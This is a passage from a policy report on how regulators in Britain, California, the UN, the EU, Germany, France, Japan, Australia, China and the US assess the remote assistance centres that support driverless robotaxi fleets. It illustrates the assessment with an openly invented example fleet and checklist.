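Unanswered requests are a useful check on the stand-alone argument. In the example fleet, a car whose request goes unanswered for 60 seconds leaves for a stopping place if it can reach one. This should happen about twice on an ordinary day. If it happens 50 times, either the centre is short of staff or the staffing calculation is wrong. The operator can also use those 50 cases to check whether its cars can find somewhere to stop.

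No single measure would prove that a centre is safe. The first two measures need to be read together, because assistants can work faster by being less accurate.

### Permits so far

Britain's passenger permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that no operator had completed the scheme's first stage in London by early September. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, reported in mid-October that none of the three prospective operators (Waymo, Wayve with Uber, and Freenow with Baidu) had formally applied. In July techUK had said that TfL was already considering pilot applications, but it may have meant informal proposals, since TfL's formal consent comes after an application to the DVSA.

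Uber and Wayve have carried paying passengers in London since 3 September, but they operate under private hire licences with a licensed driver in every car. The service needs no driverless permit, so it does not show how strictly the agencies will assess a centre.

Freenow hopes to introduce driverless Baidu cars in 2027 and is testing about 24 in the London borough of Brent, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Baidu's cars stopped all over Wuhan, so assessors have good reason to ask where the London fleet would stop if it lost contact with its servers.

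Driverless fleets were already in service in California when the department adopted its new rules in April 2026, so a company such as Waymo may not have to submit the new description of its centre until it next amends its application.

### The critics and the replies

The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the government to give TfL the power to license these services. At present TfL can only give or refuse consent. Wright reports that TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". The Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, also wants wider powers and a cap on the number of robotaxis.

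The committee was not persuaded that safety claims from American cities would hold on London's roads. The same doubt applies to remote staff, since an assistant's error rate at Californian junctions is weak evidence of how often they would make mistakes at London ones. An operator could easily test this before launch by showing its assistants recordings from London.

The Department for Transport says the pilots prioritise safety and the effects on local streets and jobs, LBC reports. In its reply to the committee, the industry group techUK argues that London should not depart from the national standard of a careful and competent driver, because other cities would then set their own rules.

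For a remote centre, techUK has a good point about standards, because the same assistant may serve several cities within an hour and cannot work to a different error rate in each. But the committee is right that the city bears the consequences when cars block a junction. The present rules allow a compromise, because the DVSA can attach conditions to a permit. TfL could refuse consent until the permit included, for example, a maximum time for clearing a blocked bus lane. The DVSA would then enforce the condition, and TfL could report breaches.

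Other critics objected to the length of the permits. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) records that 52% of respondents to the question supported a five-year maximum and 36% opposed it. Many opponents preferred a year or less because the technology changes quickly, while one private hire company questioned the need for any limit. The department kept the five-year maximum to give businesses some certainty but chose 12 to 18 months for the pilots. The shorter period seems right for a new centre because the operator can collect evidence through one full winter before applying for renewal.

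### A checklist for the example fleet

An assessor in Britain or California could work through the following questions. Some findings come from the example fleet's earlier entries, and the others are invented.

| Question | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do the description and the safety case agree? | Both state that staff do not watch the road for hazards | Accept |
| Can staff do more than advise? | Nobody can steer, but any assistant can order a stop | Accept in California, which requires this power; in Britain, settle whether it counts as advice |
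| Are there enough people in the busiest hour? | The figure of 12 assumes one request per car per hour. On a wet Friday, with one and a half, the operator's own rule requires 17 | Correct the description and the rota |
| Can every car wait out a surge? | The operator has tested single cars on every route, but has not simulated where 1,000 would stop | Require the simulation before launch |
| Would the cars and staff catch a wrong "green"? | Two assistants must agree, but both see the same camera picture | Give the second assistant another view and repeat the trials |
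| Do staff follow the procedures under load? | In a replayed busy hour, they skipped the rewound video in 6 of 40 cases that needed it | Retrain and visit again |
| Do cars reject answers that arrive too late? | Yes, in every test with added delay | Accept |
| Can the centre clear an emergency scene? | The drill took 11 minutes, against the operator's limit of five | Repeat the drill before launch |
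| Is somebody responsible for the contractor? | One named manager controls certificates at both sites, but the contractor's staff share an emergency password | Accept, with a date for replacing the password |
| Will the authority hear of changes? | The operator records every change but has not agreed which ones to report | Agree on a list, including cuts in staff |

The findings on the surge and the wrong "green" are the most serious, because a longer rota would not solve either. The operator should not launch 1,000 cars until it has dealt with both.

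A smaller fleet would shorten waits during the surge. If 500 cars asked for help within five minutes, 12 assistants would handle them all in about 21 minutes, and the last car would wait 16 minutes instead of 37. However, each car would be just as likely as before to follow a wrong "green".

In Britain, the VCA could issue an order for 500 named cars and add the rest after the simulation. In California, the department could send a notice of correction, and the operator could lower the maximum fleet size in its description to 500. But once the operator had the permit, it could put the other 500 cars on the same streets without an amended application. The department's power to reduce a fleet is an enforcement measure, so the department would probably use it only after something had gone wrong.

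## How international rules, Germany, France and others treat the centre

An operator that has satisfied the British and Californian authorities may want to use the same centre to support cars in Munich, Lyon or Osaka. It can largely keep the same staff, screens and software, but in each country a different body decides whether the centre is adequate and requires different evidence. In 2026 governments agreed on UN rules that should reduce these differences, though so far mainly for the vehicle rather than the centre.

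### Two sets of UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems (ADS). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members accept each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members decide how much of the regulation to bring into their own law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under Regulation No. 26.

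Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives a shorter estimate of about a month for entry into force.

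A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both texts rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and reports from vehicles in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of regulatory papers.

In the safety case, the manufacturer must use results from simulation, test tracks and public roads to show that the ADS can perform the whole dynamic driving task. Assessors can then run their own tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lets them consider the safety case's claims when choosing scenarios. The guidance therefore gives assessors a reason to test whether a car rejects wrong answers from remote staff only when the manufacturer claims that it does.

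The audit of the safety management system covers the manufacturer's safety policy, how it divides responsibilities and how it handles risks, but may reveal little about remote staff. A July 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would narrow part of the training guidance so that it covers only whether the manufacturer has plans to train people to manage the safety system itself.

After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report both critical occurrences, including collisions, and failures to meet the ADS requirements.

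### What the UN text contains on remote support

Regulation No. 185 refers to remote support but doesn't explain most of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal according to which the text before adoption contained 19 such references but defined only remote termination, which means disabling features of the automated driving system until somebody lifts the order. The regulation does not define remote assistance, which is most of a centre's work.

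The accompanying guidance, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, could fill some of the gap. An earlier draft stated that the drafting group had not agreed on definitions. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace this with an explanation that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that the ADS needs support for tactical functions but continues to perform the entire dynamic driving task. Tactical functions are decisions that take seconds, such as choosing a lane, and are part of the dynamic driving task. Under this wording, then, the ADS performs the whole task while a person helps with part of it. Koopman's objection to the industry's definitions would apply here too.

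According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group agreed, as a compromise to finish the document, to give no guidance on how to report that a vehicle "required remote interaction to navigate a driving situation". One manufacturer might therefore count every query its cars send, while another counts only those that changed the driving plan.

Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would stop the guidance from treating a departure from the safety case's remote procedures as a failure to meet the ADS requirements, on the grounds that the procedures are not requirements for the ADS. If the group accepted this, an assistant's failure to make the second check on a red light would not be reportable under that heading, although a resulting crash would still be reportable.

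### What the gap means for an operator

If the example fleet's cars receive approval under Regulation No. 185 in one country and go into service in another, the approval shows that an authority accepted the manufacturer's argument about the ADS. It is not evidence that the assistants answer correctly or that there are enough of them.

The authority in the second country may not notice the omission. Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also bind a country that only accepts an approval, and Britain's representative replied that they bind only the country that grants it. The authority that granted the approval may never have seen the centre, and the one accepting it may have no reason to read the safety case.

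The operator should ask the manufacturer which safety claims depend on a person answering correctly, what staff error rate it assumes, and how the cars behaved when testers withheld, delayed or falsified answers. The operator then has to write its own safety argument covering the staff, even if no UN rule requires one.

Remote assistance is a listed topic for the second phase of the UN work, which begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Britain has proposed defining four categories of remote support (termination, fleet management, assistance and driving) without adding requirements. Requirements might follow for how the ADS performs when expected support does not arrive. These would cover requests that go unanswered but not those answered wrongly, which the paper leaves to further consideration of remote assistance.

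The group has also postponed the question of how to treat a collision that the ADS contributed to by where it stopped. The Wuhan outage raised this question when it left cars stopped on main roads.

Intermediate drafts of the amendments are due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the mandate. Regulation No. 185 will take effect, at the earliest, about a year after the working party's approval. At the same pace, the first amendments would apply from early 2029 and the last from early 2030. An operator that launches in 2027 would therefore probably depend on national or European rules for the centre for at least two years.

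### The European Union

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, provides for a "remote intervention operator", who may take over the tasks of an on-board operator but must not drive. The automated driving system (ADS) must continue to perform the dynamic driving task.

The clauses listed in the method paper on remote intervention by DGITM, a French directorate, require the approval authority to consider both missing and wrong answers from the remote operator. The test scenarios include the absence of the remote operator, and the authority's assessment must cover "errors or misunderstandings of the remote operator". The manufacturer must also describe what triggers a request and what the remote operator is expected to do. Much of this could come from the system description of the example fleet.

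If remote operators are part of the manufacturer's safety concept, the vehicle must have an audiovisual link that lets passengers call an operator, and cameras that show the interior and the surroundings. The operator must be able to open powered doors. The vehicle's data recorder must store requests to the operator and the operator's inputs, which would let an investigator match a wrong "green" from the operator to what the car did next.

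The words "if applicable" weaken many of these clauses. A manufacturer that leaves remote staff out of its safety concept could avoid some of the requirements, even if its cars depend on correct answers from those staff at certain junctions. An authority should therefore compare the safety concept with a log of the cars' real requests to remote staff.

The latest amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mostly concerns automated valet parking, for which the European Commission intends to lift the limit on vehicle numbers. Other driverless vehicles that use the existing small-series exemptions remain limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year across the EU. The example fleet's operator could register 1,000 such cars for one city, but not another 1,000 of the same type for a second city that year.

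For a contracted centre, the more important change is that the manufacturer must now make arrangements to ensure that its safety management requirements also cover any organisation involved in deploying the ADS, including service providers. These arrangements may be contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system. For valet parking, the amendment also makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements, whoever runs the service, and requires an operating manual that assigns every role needed for safety.

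EU approval covers the vehicle, but member states set the conditions under which a driverless service may run. Germany and France have approached this differently.

### Germany

The 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle in operation to have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person rather than a company. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle from outside and authorise manoeuvres for it.

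If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it first enters a minimal risk condition, then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when necessary, respond to its fault messages and contact the passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition. The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously, and it sets no ratio of supervisors to vehicles.

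Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority must grant the vehicle an operating permit, and the authority responsible under state law must approve the area where it will run. The vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet operator, must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties.

As first issued, the 2022 ordinance that fills in the details requires a supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, as well as training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. If every assistant counted as a technical supervisor, the example fleet would need at least 49 people who meet these requirements to fill its 12 seats, which would be expensive. The operator should ask early whether assistants without the qualification may answer simple questions and pass manoeuvres to a few qualified supervisors. If so, it would need a separate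 waiting-time calculation for the supervisors.

An engineering background helps staff deal with a vehicle that reports a failed sensor, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognise a red light in low sun. The safety case therefore still needs the operator's own tests of its staff. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance in force since December 2025.

### France

France regulates the service as a whole. An "automated road transport system" includes the vehicles and the technical installations that support them, such as those for remote intervention, on a predefined route or in a predefined zone. The safety demonstration has to cover the entire system, and a qualified body approved by the state reviews it before the service begins. A wrong answer is therefore less likely to be overlooked than if the vehicle and the operator were covered in separate files.

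By decree, remote intervention includes activating or deactivating the system, instructing it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, and accepting a manoeuvre it proposes. It also includes telling the navigation system to change a route or a stop. Only an authorised person with a licence for the vehicle's category may intervene remotely. The rules distinguish the operators who intervene from the supervisors who check that operators follow the procedures.

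DGITM tries to set the limits of this definition. Telling a shuttle to turn off because of a hazard ahead is remote intervention, but skipping a stop because nobody wants it is a commercial decision. It suggests a rough boundary of 10 to 20 seconds. Decisions on a longer timescale, or unrelated to a hazard, would normally fall outside the definition.

Under this boundary, an assistant in the example fleet who guides one car round a van needs authorisation for remote intervention, but, oddly, a dispatcher who diverts 300 cars from a fire several minutes ahead might not. The decree's wording about routes does seem to cover the diversion. DGITM partly addresses this by noting that staff who perform other remote tasks that affect safety also need authorisation, under the safety management system. The operator would be wise to authorise its dispatchers for remote intervention too.

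The paper also points out that an assistant who zooms or turns a camera that the ADS is using could change what the ADS perceives, a problem that other rules largely do not address. DGITM suggests allowing this only when the vehicle is not carrying out a manoeuvre, or giving the assistant separate cameras. In the example fleet, an assistant could safely enlarge the picture of a school bus on the workstation, but moving the lens on the car might interfere with what the ADS perceives.

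DGITM left open whether the ministry would adopt this classification, but the paper is still useful for preparing questions for the approved body.

### Japan

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has required operators of driverless services to get a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The applicant submits an operating plan covering the vehicles, route, hours, staff and equipment. The transport ministry approves the vehicle separately.

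The operator must appoint a supervisor, who either watches the driverless service through remote equipment or rides in the vehicle. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene if none of the operator's staff are there. The example fleet's plan would therefore need to cover its roadside crews as well as its remote monitoring.

A commission that judges the service by its plan learns a lot about local arrangements but may learn little about how often staff give wrong answers. The same may be true of a Californian official working from a description. Here too, the operator could add the results of a trial that uses local recordings.

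### Australia and China

Australia has not finished its Automated Vehicle Safety Law. In April 2024 the National Transport Commission proposed two ways to assign responsibility for remote operation in *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS*. The company answerable for the ADS could have a duty to ensure safe remote operation "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if it hired a contractor to do the work. Alternatively, a separate remote operations company could obtain its own certificate from the new regulator.

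To qualify, that company would have to show that it has a corporate presence in Australia, enough money and the ability to record and share data. It would also have to submit a safety management system for remote operations and explain how this fits with the one for the ADS. The Commission warned that overlapping duties could make it unclear who is responsible, and thought the separate certificate might be unnecessary while the market is young.

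Under either model, each assistant or remote driver could have a personal duty to take care and follow reasonable directions. That duty could discourage people from reporting their own errors, as could Waymo's practice of withdrawing certificates after a mistake, so the regulator would need to protect those who do report them.

China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. Operators should check whether the final standard keeps the June draft's clause on failed remote assistance.

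China has also set a ratio. The transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas, with the city's consent, if there is at least one officer for every three cars. The example fleet would need 334 officers on duty instead of 12. Pony.ai's figure of 20 cars per remote operator suggests that some cities do not apply the ratio literally, or that companies and officials count different staff. An applicant should ask the city which staff count towards the ratio.

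### The United States federal government

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal body approves a driverless fleet's centre before launch. The new UN text does not automatically change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty should begin its own process to incorporate all or part of a global regulation, and must notify the UN forum if it finds it cannot.

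NHTSA may add a chapter on remote assistance to its voluntary guidance. The chapter would give companies a common starting point but would not require them to submit anything. The plans are open for comment until 31 July 2027.

The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for an ADS. If the safety case had to show only that the ADS can drive safely, it could leave out errors by remote centre staff. California explicitly requires remote operations to be covered. Until Congress passes such a law, a company needs to meet the requirements of the states in which it operates.

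### The rules side by side

The table leaves out Britain and California. If the last column names a body to consult, the operator should agree with that body on the form of any visit before applying.

| Rules | Who is responsible | Powers of remote staff | Ratio | Main evidence | On-site check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Manufacturer | Mostly undefined | None | Safety case, audited safety management, in-service reports | Audit of the manufacturer; a visit to the centre is not certain |
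| EU | Manufacturer | Assistance; no driving | None | Safety documents and analysis, including staff errors | Vehicle tests that include a remote operator overriding the ADS |
| Germany | Keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer, each with separate duties | Deactivate the vehicle; release manoeuvres | None | Vehicle permit, approved area, staff qualifications | Consult the state authority |
| France | Those who organise and run the service | Instruct, interrupt or accept manoeuvres; change routes | None | Safety demonstration for the whole system | Consult the approved body |
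| Japan | Permit holder, with an appointed supervisor | Supervise; respond to stops and crashes | None | Operating plan | Consult the public safety commission |
| Australia (2024 proposal) | ADS company, or a certified remote operations company | Assistance and driving | None | Safety management system that covers remote operations | Undecided |
| China | Operator, with the city's consent | Remote safety officers for driverless taxis in designated areas | One officer to three taxis in the 2023 trial guidelines | Compliance with the national standard; local conditions | Consult the city |
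| US federal | Manufacturer | No federal rule | None | No approval before launch; voluntary guidance | None before launch |

### Reusing one description

The operator of the example fleet could use the same ten headings for its system description in all of these countries, but would have to rewrite part of nearly every entry.

| Item | Can stay | Must change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | What the centre does not do | Area, hours, speeds and largest fleet |
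| Functions | Who or what performs the dynamic driving task | The legal name of each function |
| Authority | The limits that the software enforces | Who may use each power |
| Triggers | General ones, such as ten seconds without a way forward | Signals, gestures and traffic rules |
| Staffing rule | The method of calculation | Request rates, qualifications and any ratio |
| Data and link | The workstation and cut-off delays | Measured delays and local coverage |
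| Fallback | The order of steps | Stopping places and crew times |
| Sites | Security and backup power | Location and data protection rules |
| Interfaces | Handovers inside the company | Police, fire service, towing firms and regulator |
| Change history | The record itself | Which changes need notice or approval |

Legal names need the most care, because a single power can fall under several. For example, an assistant's order to stop a car counts in France as interrupting a manoeuvre, which only an authorised person may do. In Germany it may count as deactivation, one of the technical supervisor's two defining powers. Under Regulation No. 185 it might be remote termination, depending on whether the order disables the ADS or only holds the car still. The operator should describe the physical effect once, in plain words, and add the local term beside it.

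Evidence about software transfers to another country more readily than evidence about people. A car that rejects every answer based on a picture more than 1.5 seconds old will do so in Lyon as well as in San Francisco if it runs the same software. An assistant's error rate may not transfer. In Germany, for example, drivers may pass a stationary school bus that has its hazard lights flashing, as long as they drive at walking pace and endanger nobody, so an assistant trained on American stop arms would be answering the wrong question. The operator has to rewrite the question, retrain the staff and measure the errors again with German recordings.

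A centre that serves several countries also needs to recalculate its queue. A free assistant may not be authorised for France, or may lack the technical qualification needed for a manoeuvre in Germany. These restrictions lengthen waits in the same way as requiring separate certificates for different types of request.
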